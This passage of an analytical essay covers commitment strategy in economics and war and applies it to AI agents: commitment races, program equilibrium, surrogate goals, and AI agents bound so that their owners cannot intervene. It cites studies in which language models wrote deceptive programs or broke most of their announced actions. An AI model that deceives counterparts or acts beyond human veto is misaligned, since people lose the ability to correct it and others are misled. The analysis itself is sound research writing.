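If A waits, each firm makes *D*/3, the price is *D*/3, and A earns *D*²/9. The average of *D*² is 120² + *s*², so A expects 1,600 + *s*²/9. A gains the extra *s*²/9 because it can sell more when the price is high and less when it is low. Waiting beats committing when *s*²/9 is more than 200, so *s* must be above about 42, or 35% of average demand.

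Suppose *D* is equally likely to be 75 or 165, so *s* is 45. Committing earns A 450 in the weak market and 3,150 in the strong one, an average of 1,800. Waiting earns 625 or 3,025, an average of 1,825. The 35% threshold would be different with other costs or another demand curve.

When A commits, uncertainty also helps B, because B can still adjust. B's expected profit in this example would be about 1,406, compared with 900 if demand were certain.

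Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, studied this trade-off in a more general model. Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, reports their finding that a leader should commit when uncertainty is modest but not when demand is volatile enough. Spencer and Brander assumed that a firm invests either before or after learning about demand, but not both.

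Commitment becomes more attractive when a firm can commit to a minimum and still expand later. In the example, suppose A commits to at least 37.5 units but can still make more. If demand is weak, A makes 37.5 units, B makes 18.75, and A earns about 703. If demand is strong, A expands, both firms make 55, and A earns 3,025. The average is about 1,864, which is better than either committing fully or waiting. Ruble credits Maggi with a general version of this result, that some early investment pays as long as conditions cannot become so bad that producing anything would lose money.

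### Which firm stays committed?

Dewit and Leahy (1999), in *Fighting over Uncertain Demand*, study two firms that can each invest in lower production costs before learning about demand (commit) or afterward (wait). If the firms are identical and uncertainty is low, both commit, although both would earn more if they waited. If uncertainty is high, both wait. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

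In the quantity contest, when uncertainty is low, both firms commit even though each would do better if both waited. With *s* at 30, each firm would expect a profit of 1,700 if both waited. But a firm that committed alone would expect 1,800 and leave the other with 1,125, so both commit and each expects 1,600.

If one firm has lower costs, it will still commit at levels of uncertainty where its rival would rather wait. It sells more, so it gains more when its rival cuts back, while the ability to adjust to demand is worth about the same to both. When the cost difference is large and uncertainty is in a middle range, the lower-cost firm always leads and its rival always follows. Cheaper investment also makes firms willing to commit under greater uncertainty. These results suggest that firms more often use commitment to extend a lead than to catch up.

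A government may prefer its own companies to stay flexible. In *Rivalry in uncertain export markets*, Dewit and Leahy (2004) consider a government that sets an export subsidy before a home firm and a foreign firm decide when to invest. At intermediate levels of uncertainty, the government may set a lower subsidy than it otherwise would so that the home firm waits. The government has already moved first by fixing the subsidy, and the country gains if the firm can still adapt to demand.

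Boyer and Moreaux (1995), in *Capacity Commitment Versus Flexibility*, apply similar reasoning to factories. Flexible manufacturing systems cost more to install but can switch between products and volumes more cheaply. In their model, a flexible system becomes more valuable to a firm as demand becomes more volatile. In medium-sized markets with steady demand, firms can fall into what Boyer and Moreaux call a flexibility trap, with more flexibility than is good for their profits.

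Boyer and Moreaux also find that stronger competitive pressure, such as customers who react more to price, leads firms to switch from inflexible to flexible technology one at a time. The argument about AI depends on competition pushing firms the other way. Changing what a factory makes is different from undoing what an AI system has done, but the result shows that competition doesn't always favor firms that can't reverse their choices.

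### A checklist for commitments

To make a rival yield, a firm or state might remove the ability to undo what an AI system does. Doing so is likely to benefit it only if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Can the rival find out that the undo is gone, and understand what that means, before it makes its own choice? If checking is difficult, will the rival bother?
2. Would bringing the undo back cost more than the firm would save by giving in? This has to remain true even if suppliers, owners or contract partners are willing to help, and the firm must not be able to bring the undo back in secret.
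3. Will the step be final before the rival has settled its own plans?
4. Is the rival able to back down, and is backing down its best response? Against a newcomer, the test is whether entering the market would lose it money.
5. Does the step close off retreat while leaving the firm able to correct mistakes and to expand?
6. Is the gain from the rival's response larger than what the firm could earn by waiting to learn more, both about demand and about how often the AI makes mistakes?

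## What happens when both sides can bind themselves through AI agents?

Schelling's house buyer needed a third party to hold a bet, or a board of directors that couldn't meet for months. An AI agent might make such a commitment easier. Its owner can give it fixed instructions and then give up the means of changing them. The other side can, in principle, read the agent's code to check what it will do. The agent can also act before its owner can countermand it, as the one at PocketOS did in nine seconds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches terms from game theory with terms from machine learning, lists frozen weights as the counterpart of a credible commitment. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behavior, and freezing them prevents further training from changing it.

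Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, imagine two people, Rita and Robert, who disagree about which restaurant, job candidate or supplier to choose and leave the decision to their AI assistants. If Rita's assistant commits first, Rita gets her way. Gabriel and colleagues therefore expect the assistants that commit fastest and most firmly to be the most successful from their users' point of view. But they also warn that Robert may come to trust Rita less without realizing that her assistant is to blame, or may bypass the assistant altogether.

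This forecast is deduced from the game of chicken, so it holds only if Robert can see the commitment and would rather give way than have no agreement. Gabriel and colleagues also say that a firm can gain a commitment advantage by using AI to bring products to market sooner. Being early is a strategic advantage only if rivals cut back in response.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a commitment made through an AI agent may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. They argue that this gives people a further reason to delegate to AI.

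### Which undo has to go?

Their claim covers only part of undo capacity. Suppose A's agent will carry out a threat that hurts both sides if B refuses a demand. B will believe this only if nobody on A's side can easily call the action off after B refuses. A therefore has to give up its veto over that action and any chance to interrupt it. A also has to give up easy rollback, since it would want to reverse a step that hurts A as well. It has to give up fallback only if that would let its staff take over and give in. A can keep the rest of its undo capacity, including its means of correcting ordinary mistakes.

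False alarms are harder to deal with. If the agent wrongly concludes that B has refused, A will want a human to step in. But a human who can stop the agent after a false alarm can usually also stop it after a real refusal. Hammond and colleagues warn that this could be disastrous when the stakes are high, as with automated nuclear threats.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that AI systems will easily prove what they have bound themselves to do. Developers train today's systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so reading the code may not show how they will behave. Similarly, biologists still can't explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does. Even a transparent agent might have arranged a way out before anyone inspected it. Sending a delegate doesn't help if the delegate is as hard to understand as the system that sent it. Simple automatic devices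 are easier to check, but they suit threats better than complicated trade deals. More complex methods, such as having a much more powerful system vouch for both sides, need the other side's help, and the target of a threat has no reason to provide it.

### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to attach them to an offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. Suppose a buyer and a seller would both accept any price between $15,000 and $20,000 for a house, but they bargain by letter, and an offer binds its writer on signing. The buyer signs an offer of $16,000. Before it arrives, the seller signs a demand for $19,000. There is no sale, because both are bound to prices that don't match.

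A bargainer who can't receive letters has an advantage, provided the other side knows this, because no letter can stop that bargainer from committing. An AI agent that ignores incoming messages would have the same advantage. If both sides use such agents, neither can use a warning to stop the other from committing.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how AI systems could race to commit before one another. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its actions will usually give in to a credible threat, so whoever commits first can control what it does. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, even though all of them would do better if they learned more first.

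Agents can clash even if they aren't greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying. One defines bullying as demanding more than a textbook rule for dividing gains allows, and the other uses a different rule. If A's rule gives A 55% and B's rule gives B 52%, each will treat the other's demand as bullying, and they will end up at war.

### Two demands for 60 percent

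The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's.

Suppose the resource is worth 100 and the AIs would split it evenly if neither locked in. If only A locks in, A gets 60 and B gets 40. If both lock in, they fight and get nothing. Let *x* be the chance that B locks in before it can see what A has done. If A locks in, it gets 60 unless B does the same, so it expects 60(1 − *x*). If A holds back, it gets 40 if B locks in and 50 otherwise, so it expects 50 − 10*x*. A's expected gain from locking in is the difference, 10 − 50*x*.

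| Chance that B locks in without seeing A's move | A locks in | A holds back | Gain from locking in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 10% | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| 20% | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 30% | 42 | 47 | −5 |
| 50% | 30 | 45 | −15 |

Locking in is better than staying flexible only if the chance that the other side also locks in is below 20%. If each side lost 150 in a fight, instead of ending up with nothing, the limit would be 5%.

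B can do the same calculation. As in the game of chicken, one AI may lock in while the other holds back. Either AI could be the one that locks in, so there are two such equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which occurs. In a third equilibrium, each AI locks in 20% of the time. They then fight one time in 25, and each side gets 48 on average, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

Faster agents make a clash more likely if verification doesn't speed up too. Suppose each AI will lock in unless it has verified that the other already has. Each is ready at a random moment within the same ten seconds, and verification takes one second. If they are ready less than a second apart, the second can't detect the first's commitment in time, so both lock in. The chance of this is 19%. If the ten-second window shrinks to two seconds and verification still takes one, the chance rises to 75%.

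When the chance of a clash is 19%, each side still does slightly better by racing. If they don't clash, each is equally likely to get 60 or 40, so a side that races averages 50 × 0.81, or 40.5. A side that holds back while the other races gets 40. Both therefore race, and each expects 9.5 less than it would get from an even split.

Each AI could try to avoid a fight by demanding 60 unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that this may not work because, if B knows that A will back down after a clash, B can commit permanently to demanding 60 and collect it at no risk. Each AI therefore has a reason to give up its ability to back down.

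### Commitments that depend on the other side's

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes between unconditional commitments and commitments that depend on what others do. The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so a player who unconditionally commits to cooperating lets the other collect 5 by defecting.

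Now suppose each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing. Both could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, and each would get 3. If one player submitted anything else, the other program would defect and that player would get at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004.

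Programs can enforce unfair deals just as well. In the contest over 100, A could submit a program that demands 60 and fights any program that won't accept 40. B would do best to accept, unless B had already submitted the same program with the roles reversed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that commitments like these can support any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. But to agree on one outcome, the players may first have to agree on what would have happened without a deal, and each may claim that it would have won.

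There are practical problems too. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that the other side may not be able to inspect the whole program, or someone may change it after the inspection. Hammond and colleagues say that mutual code reading has yet to find practical applications. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried it in the laboratory by having language models write programs for such games. The models produced both cooperative and deceptive programs.

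A program equilibrium doesn't preserve people's ability to undo what AI does either. If an owner can overrule the program after the other side has read it, the other side learns little from it about what will happen.

### Making a clash less destructive

Another approach accepts that both sides may lock in and tries to limit the damage, but this can backfire. Suppose a mediator guarantees each AI 25 after a clash instead of nothing. Locking in is now less risky, so it is the better choice whenever the chance that the other AI does the same is below 40%. In the third equilibrium, each AI locks in 40% of the time, they clash 16% of the time, and each gets 46 on average, compared with 48 without the mediator.

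A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, and some better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. One way to achieve this is to keep everyone's incentives the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a scheme that would work in the contest over 100. The two AIs write "lock in" or "hold back" on paper and bind themselves to divide the resource accordingly. If both write "lock in," they give the whole 100 to an outsider instead of fighting. Each then gets nothing, just as they would from a fight.

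Every combination of choices pays the same as before, so the AIs have no reason to choose differently. But the outsider will pay in advance for the right to collect. If the outsider expects each AI to write "lock in" 20% of the time, this right is worth 4 on average. The AIs sell it for 4 and take 2 each, which raises each one's expected payoff from 48 to 50.

The scheme works only if the AIs make no other commitments before the sale, the outsider can't influence their choices, and the sale price doesn't change what each AI expects the other to do. Payments just between the two AIs wouldn't be enough, because every outcome except the fight already divides the full 100.

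Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several types of safe Pareto improvement on random two-player games, with 50,000 games for each size, from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other made improvements more common and larger, but also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use.

The Center on Long-Term Risk works on a related idea called a *surrogate goal*. An AI adopts a goal that doesn't matter to its owner, so that an opponent threatens that goal instead of something the owner values. The threat then does less harm if the opponent carries it out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models.

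The center lists several unsolved problems. An agent might demand more because it expects a clash to do less damage, as in the mediator example. Surrogate goals may also work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. And if developers forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal after a war has killed the people who could approve it. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is available to approve them.

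### A chance to withdraw

A third proposal is a waiting period. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed time, for example a minute. Before then, its maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. Only the party that registered second can make its decision depend on the other's.

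Suppose A registers its demand for 60, and B registers the same demand a second later without having seen A's. B can decide to withdraw unless A does. A then gets 60 and B gets 40. Going first is still an advantage, so the two sides still race to commit, but a near tie no longer has to end in a fight.

The decisions have to stay sealed, or the agents would race to prove they won't withdraw. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, which is meant to discourage leaks. But an agent might still announce its decision and have a trusted proxy seal it. B might also refuse to withdraw, hoping A will be too frightened to continue. The biggest difficulty is that the system can't prevent agents from binding themselves somewhere else, and an agent that is already good at this has little reason to join.

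Unlike the other two proposals, this one includes a way to undo a commitment. If the waiting period lasted a day instead of a minute, a human owner could use it to veto the commitment. Hammond and colleagues similarly recommend keeping humans in the loop in high-stakes settings and having agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly. But a rival could exploit a right to renegotiate that never expired, just as it could exploit the promise to back down after a clash.

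### Would capable agents avoid the trap?

AI systems clever enough to get into a commitment race may also be clever enough to avoid one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that such systems need not hurry, because each can avoid looking at the other's commitment, think for as long as it likes, and then commit to a demand close to half.

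The post also proposes punishments that grow with the size of the conflict. If each side claims 51% of a pie, the punishments leave each with 47%. If each claimed 60%, they would leave each with 20%. Both sides would therefore lose little from a small misjudgment but much more from a large one.

A commenter gave a different reason for optimism: refusing unfair offers can deter agents from making themselves immovable. In reply, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the post's argument. An agent might do better to give in to rivals that bound themselves before they could know it would make this exception, because giving in avoids a fight and can't have encouraged them to commit. But if agents make this exception, a rival that commits early without thinking it through can win after all. The author conceded that the commenter's explanation might be the better one, but was now less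 certain that commitment races end fairly.

Kokotajlo anticipated the general objection in *The Commitment Races problem*. Agents face pressure to commit before they have finished thinking, so even a very capable agent may not yet be wise when it binds itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks capable AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but it worries that they or their developers will already have ruled out that option by mistake. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements.

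### How language models bargain now

In the Nash demand game, each player names a share, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. Two demands for 60% would end in the same disaster as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including this one. When the models played each other, their average demands clustered between 32% and 51%.

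A model's cooperation rate was a poor predictor of how much it demanded. Rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% and changed sharply between model generations, so these results may not hold for newer models. The demands are also weak evidence of how a model would behave if it could bind itself first.

Some agents may treat another's words as a commitment even when nothing enforces them. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models played ten rounds of each of six games, and in each round they made a private plan, announced an action and then acted. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the most deceptive conditions, models had privately planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, which led to unequal payoffs from the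 first round to the last. An agent could win concessions by bluffing a rival that takes announcements at face value, and still be free to change course.

Real contracts may not solve the problem either. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models that could negotiate binding agreements bargained poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions.

Moving first can be an advantage even without commitment. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) simulated camera sales and found that the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favored the first proposal they received, which made a fast response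 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. In such a market, a business that had a person approve every offer would lose sales to faster rivals, even if none of them had committed to anything.

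## Has burning bridges won real contests?

The best-known story about a winning commitment is about Hernán Cortés, the Spanish captain who supposedly burned his ships in Mexico in 1519 so that his army had to conquer or die. Slantchev (2005) tells this story as fact in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, a lecture for international relations students, and adds that burning the ships made some of the opposition surrender.

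The Spaniards bored holes in their ships or ran them aground rather than burning them, then used some of the wood to fortify their new town of Veracruz, according to Navarrete (2019) in *Destruir las naves, una decisión estratégica*. They kept the metal fittings, which they couldn't have replaced in Mexico, whereas timber was fairly easy to get. Mexica Podcast's *burning the boats and sinking the ships* reports that one early writer described five ships beached and four sunk, while another, who was there, counted six or seven scuttled. It also notes that Cortés had a shipbuilder with him. A year and a half later, the Spaniards used the fittings in a small fleet that attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, across its lake. They could also have used them to build ships for the voyage home.

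Navarrete explains the scuttling mainly by its effect on Cortés's own men. Many were frightened or still loyal to the governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had defied, and without ships they could not return to Cuba. Cortés and his captains faced a death sentence there, so they had little to lose by giving up the voyage back. Navarrete does not list frightening the Aztecs among the purposes. The Spaniards were also counting on local allies, whom they had spent three months winning over.

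Cortés won, but not necessarily because he scuttled his ships. According to HistoryNet's review of *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Matthew Restall sees Cortés as a mediocre and very lucky captain who survived a war among indigenous peoples, with smallpox also playing a part. The victors then wrote a history that glorified their own role.

### A fleet on fire in Africa

Agathocles, the ruler of Syracuse in Sicily, really did burn his ships. In 310 BC, with Carthage besieging his city, he slipped out with sixty ships and landed an army near Carthage. He told his soldiers that he had promised the fleet to two goddesses in return for a safe crossing, and he and his captains set fire to it. He gave up less than it seemed, because the Carthaginian navy was too strong for the ships to carry the army home after a defeat, and guarding them would have taken men he needed on land.

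The soldiers lost heart as they watched their ships burn, so Agathocles marched them straight to a rich town that they could plunder. The Carthaginians didn't yield either. They knew he had burned his ships, but at first they thought he had trapped himself. They collected the bronze prows, and their general in Sicily used the news to press Syracuse to surrender.

The invasion did help Syracuse, because Carthage called 5,000 soldiers home from the siege. But Carthage did so because an enemy army was capturing towns near it, and that would have been just as alarming if the army still had its ships.

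Agathocles won battles in Africa for almost three years, then built new ships and sailed home to deal with his enemies in Sicily. Carthage destroyed much of his army while he was away. He returned, lost another battle, and had no transports for the survivors, so he tried to leave in secret. His soldiers arrested him, but he got free and sailed away with a few companions. The soldiers killed the sons he had left behind and made peace with Carthage. Building new ships had let Agathocles escape the commitment he made by burning the fleet, but his army remained bound by it.

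Other famous cases may never have happened. The claim that Alexander the Great burned his ships comes from executive consultants and motivational speakers, according to Konik's *On commitment and burning your ships behind you*. A similar story about Tariq ibn Ziyad's invasion of Spain in 711 seems to have first appeared centuries later.

### Fighting harder is not the same as scaring the enemy

Cutting off an army's retreat can work in two ways. The soldiers may fight harder because they can't run, and the enemy may back off because it expects a harder fight. Slantchev illustrates the second effect with an imaginary version of the Battle of Stalingrad, in which the Red Army blows up the only bridge behind it and the Germans, who would rather not fight, leave the city alone. In the real battle, Slantchev notes, the river and the threat of being shot for desertion blocked the Soviet soldiers'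 retreat. The Germans attacked anyway, because Hitler wanted the city, and lost to soldiers who may well have fought harder because they couldn't retreat.

In *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes*, Pecorino (2018) uses a model to separate the two effects. Suppose A and B fight over something worth 100, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The loser gets nothing, and each side's effort is subtracted from its payoff whether it wins or loses. Each will put in 25, win half the time and have an average payoff of 25. Now suppose B burns a bridge, so that losing would lower its payoff by another 100. B raises its effort to about 44, A cuts back to about 22, and B wins two times in three. But B's average payoff falls from 25 to about −11, because it puts in more effort and suffers more when it loses.

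In Pecorino's model, as long as both sides keep fighting, burning a bridge always makes victory more likely but leaves the side that does it worse off on average. It benefits that side only if the opponent gives up. The opponent can't be made to give up in the example, because a side with a small share of the effort still has a fair chance of winning. But it can be if the side that tries harder has a chance of winning greater than its share of the effort. Suppose the chances depend on each side's effort raised to the power of 1.5. If neither side burns a bridge, each gains 12.5 on average. If B commits to losing an extra 60 in defeat, A no longer expects to gain from fighting and concedes, and B collects the full 100.

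Pecorino also considers the opposite tactic of making defeat less painful for the enemy. While both sides are fighting, this always leaves both better off. One example is offering asylum to a dictator who might otherwise cling to power.

In this model, B wins more often after burning the bridge but would have done better to leave it standing, so win rates alone are a misleading way to judge commitments.

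### The failures that nobody studies

Stories about commitment also suffer from *survivorship bias*, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived or succeeded enough to attract attention. Suppose 100 firms bet everything on one plan and another 100 hedge. Of the firms that bet everything, 20 become stars and 60 close, while of those that hedge, 5 become stars and 10 close. A writer who studied all 25 stars would correctly report that four out of five had bet everything. But a firm that bet everything would be three times as likely to close as to become a star.

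Michael Raynor, a consultant at Deloitte, argued in *The Strategy Paradox* (2007) that the business strategies with the best chance of great success are also the most likely to fail, because they commit a firm to one guess about the future. One of the book's main examples is Sony's Betamax video recorder, a well-made plan that failed because the market developed in a way Sony hadn't foreseen. The book relies heavily on company histories that Raynor chose. They show convincingly that a bold plan can fail through bad luck, but they can't establish how often bold plans fail. If Raynor is right, commitment makes results more extreme without necessarily making them better on average.

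Whether commitment worked for Polaroid depends on how much of the company's history one considers. Pecorino cites Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff's argument that Polaroid, by selling only instant cameras, committed itself to fighting any competitor with everything it had. When Kodak began selling instant cameras in 1976, Polaroid sued and eventually won. Kodak left the market in 1986 and later paid Polaroid $925 million.

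But Polaroid's commitment had not kept Kodak out of the market. Kodak left because a court found that it had infringed Polaroid's patents, and a company with many products could have enforced the same patents. A case study written in 1991 would have called Polaroid's commitment a success, but its dependence on instant photography became a weakness as digital cameras spread, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

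### Spare factories and empty casino floors

Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by studying every firm in a set of industries, whether or not it did well. Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, did this for 38 chemical products. In models by Spence and Dixit, established producers can try to deter newcomers by building plants before they need them. If the chemical producers had done this often, they should have invested differently from the newcomers, who had nobody to deter. Lieberman found that established producers rarely built spare capacity to deter entry, and that the two groups generally invested in similar ways.

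This is good evidence that firms seldom used the tactic in these industries, but it doesn't show that the tactic fails when firms do use it. Firms may have had good reasons to avoid it. A newcomer might have entered anyway, or the plant might have cost more than a monopoly was worth.

Spare capacity probably did work in the magnesium industry. *The Magnesium Industry in Transition* (Lieberman, 2000) describes how Dow Chemical defended its position when several firms announced plans to enter the market in the 1960s. Dow promised aluminum companies, which were both customers and potential rivals, six years of gradual price cuts. It also announced that it was restarting idle capacity, and began building another plant but stopped partway. Two start-ups entered and ran into serious technical problems, and a small existing competitor closed. By the early 1970s, Dow was again the only American producer.

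Dow had not paid the full cost of the spare capacity behind this threat. Much of it came from a plant that the American government had built during the Second World War, which Dow bought at an auction where nobody else bid. Lieberman notes that Dow never built spare capacity for this purpose when it would have had to pay for all of it. The half-finished plant was also a cautious commitment, since Dow could complete it or leave it as it was.

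In the early 1970s, Dow ended the price program and growing demand used up its spare capacity. In 1974 it doubled its price. The aluminum company Alcoa opened a magnesium plant in 1976. The timing fits the idea that Dow's spare capacity had kept Alcoa out, but higher prices and a larger market would have attracted Alcoa anyway. Dow left the industry in 1998, after cheap imports had weakened it and storms had damaged its last plant.

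Deterrence is hard to measure because when it succeeds, no newcomer appears. One solution is to compare situations where deterrence could matter with situations where it couldn't. In *Strategic Entry Deterrence and the Behavior of Pharmaceutical Incumbents Prior to Patent Expiration* (2011), Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison reasoned that a drug maker doesn't need to deter competitors from a tiny market and can't deter them from a huge one, so if it is trying to deter them, it should behave differently in medium-sized markets. They found fairly weak evidence that drug makers did so.

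American casinos provide stronger evidence. Companies often announce plans for a new casino long before it opens, and some of these plans fail. *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence* finds that existing casinos expanded when a competitor planned to open nearby, but only if it was uncertain whether the plan would go ahead. If they had expanded just to prepare for competition, they should also have expanded when the new casino was certain to open. The average expansion, 2,300 square feet, was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the plan would fail.

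The effect is modest, and the plans may have differed in other ways that affected both the expansions and the failures. The study also finds that deterrence is most viable when newcomers already face other serious obstacles. A commitment may be enough to stop a struggling plan but much less useful against a strong one.

Cassiman and Uzunca (2023) argue in *Entry diversion* that an established firm's investment can make one part of an industry less attractive, so that newcomers enter another part instead. The firm has then protected one product without reducing the number of companies it may have to compete with later.

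### What people do when someone else goes first

Laboratory researchers can ensure that a commitment is visible and irreversible, and can record failures as well as successes. In a Berlin experiment published in 2000, Huck and Müller found support for commitment on one point. Leaders could still profit from going first when followers received slightly unreliable reports of what the leaders had done.

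In another experiment, leaders gained less than theory predicts. Huck, Müller and Normann (2001), in *Stackelberg Beats Cournot*, had students play firms in the quantity contest. In their version, theory predicts that each firm will make 8 units if both choose at the same time. If one goes first, it should make 12 and the other should cut back to 6. On average, the leaders made less than 12 and the followers made more than 6. Total output was still higher than when both firms chose at the same time, which would be good for customers.

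The original quantity contest shows how vulnerable a leader is to this behavior. Once A has committed to 60 units, B would profit most by making 30, but suppose B resents the commitment and makes more.

| B makes | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 33 | 1,620 | 891 |
| 36 | 1,440 | 864 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 800 |

If B makes 36, it gives up 36 in profit and reduces A's by 360. A would then have done better not to commit, which would have earned it 1,600. B doesn't need to be very angry to think this worthwhile. It might also be acting in its long-term interest, if it expects to face A again and wants to discourage A from taking the lead.

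Huck, Müller and Normann went on to let the players decide when to act. In *To Commit or Not to Commit* (2002), each firm could fix its output early, without knowing whether the other was doing the same, or wait to see what the other did. Theory predicted that one firm would lead and the other would follow, but this almost never happened. Players often produced the same amounts as if they had chosen at the same time, and sometimes cooperated to keep output low.

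Students playing for small sums may care more about fairness than managers do, and a manager who retaliates is spending shareholders' money. But a real follower has more ways to retaliate than a student who can only choose a quantity. These experiments are evidence against assuming that a rival will accept someone else's commitment and make the best of it.

### Leaders who leave themselves a way out

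The best-developed theory of how states commit themselves concerns public threats. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can show that a threat is serious. A leader can *tie hands* by creating a penalty for backing down later, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish the leader for breaking. Political scientists call this penalty an *audience cost*. A leader can also *sink costs* by spending money now that can't be recovered whatever happens next, for example on moving troops.

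Suppose that giving way in a dispute is worth 0 to a government and going to war is worth −20. It would rather give way, so its threat to fight isn't credible. If it publicly promises to fight and would lose 30 by breaking that promise, giving way is worth −30 and war is still worth −20, so it will fight. If it spends 30 on moving troops instead, giving way is worth −30 and war −50, so it would still rather give way. The spending can persuade a rival only by showing that the government cares enough about the dispute to spend the money.

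Moving troops can both sink costs and tie a leader's hands. Slantchev points out that once an army is in position, part of the cost of a war has already been paid and the chance of winning is higher, so fighting becomes more attractive. Fearon's model suggests that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands makes war more likely.

Slantchev gives an example where neither method worked. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government publicly staked its reputation on disarming Saddam Hussein and sent troops to the region. Hussein still didn't concede. Slantchev explains that an army can't stay ready for war indefinitely, which may have encouraged Hussein to wait to see whether the Americans would go home.

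Two studies then examined whether leaders in real crises tie their hands at all. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for signs that audience costs had mattered and found hardly any. They give several reasons. Leaders usually think it unwise to make a threat that leaves them no way out. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said before, and they care about national honor whether or not the leader has made a threat. And the authoritarian governments that democracies threaten may not understand how voters constrain a democratic leader.

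In *Audience Costs*, Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. He argued that leaders generally value their freedom of action, and that opponents judge a leader's resolve from the whole political situation, not just from public statements.

President Kennedy combined public firmness with private flexibility during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, though it is often told as a victory for firmness. He announced a naval blockade of Cuba on television and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. Slantchev explains that a blockade had an advantage over an air strike because it left the Soviets to decide whether to take the next step toward war. It also left Kennedy with choices about what to do if they took it. Kennedy privately assured the Soviets that American missiles would leave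 Turkey, a concession the public didn't learn about for years.

Supporters of the theory have an explanation for the lack of historical cases. Kenneth Schultz pointed out in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) that leaders avoid making empty threats if they would be punished heavily for backing down. The leaders we see backing down are therefore the ones who expected little punishment, and the full penalty may be real even though hardly anyone suffers it. This is survivorship bias again, but here it would lead us to underestimate the power of commitment instead of overestimating it.

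Researchers can avoid this problem by surveying people about invented crises. Michael Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, told some Americans about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict and others about a president who threatened to intervene and then didn't. About 16 percentage points more people disapproved of the second president, so voters seem to punish empty threats.

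Later surveys made the penalty look less binding. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found that some of the disapproval comes from people who disliked the president's threat in the first place. A leader can't win these people back by carrying it out. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that presidents who back down lose less support if they cite new information to justify it. A rival who knows this has less reason to believe a leader's threat.

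The surveys also don't show whether foreign governments change course. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) found that when states tried to force others to give something up, threats from democracies were no more successful than threats from other governments. Democracies should have had an advantage, because voters can remove their leaders, which should make it easier for those leaders to tie their hands.

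Schultz's reply means the historical record can't rule out audience costs. But the theory also requires leaders to bind themselves deliberately and opponents to notice, and records of crises show both less often than the theory predicts. Fully irreversible steps seem to be rarer still. Slantchev says policymakers are very reluctant to burn bridges, because disaster is certain if the opponent fails to understand.

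### Where commitment often wins

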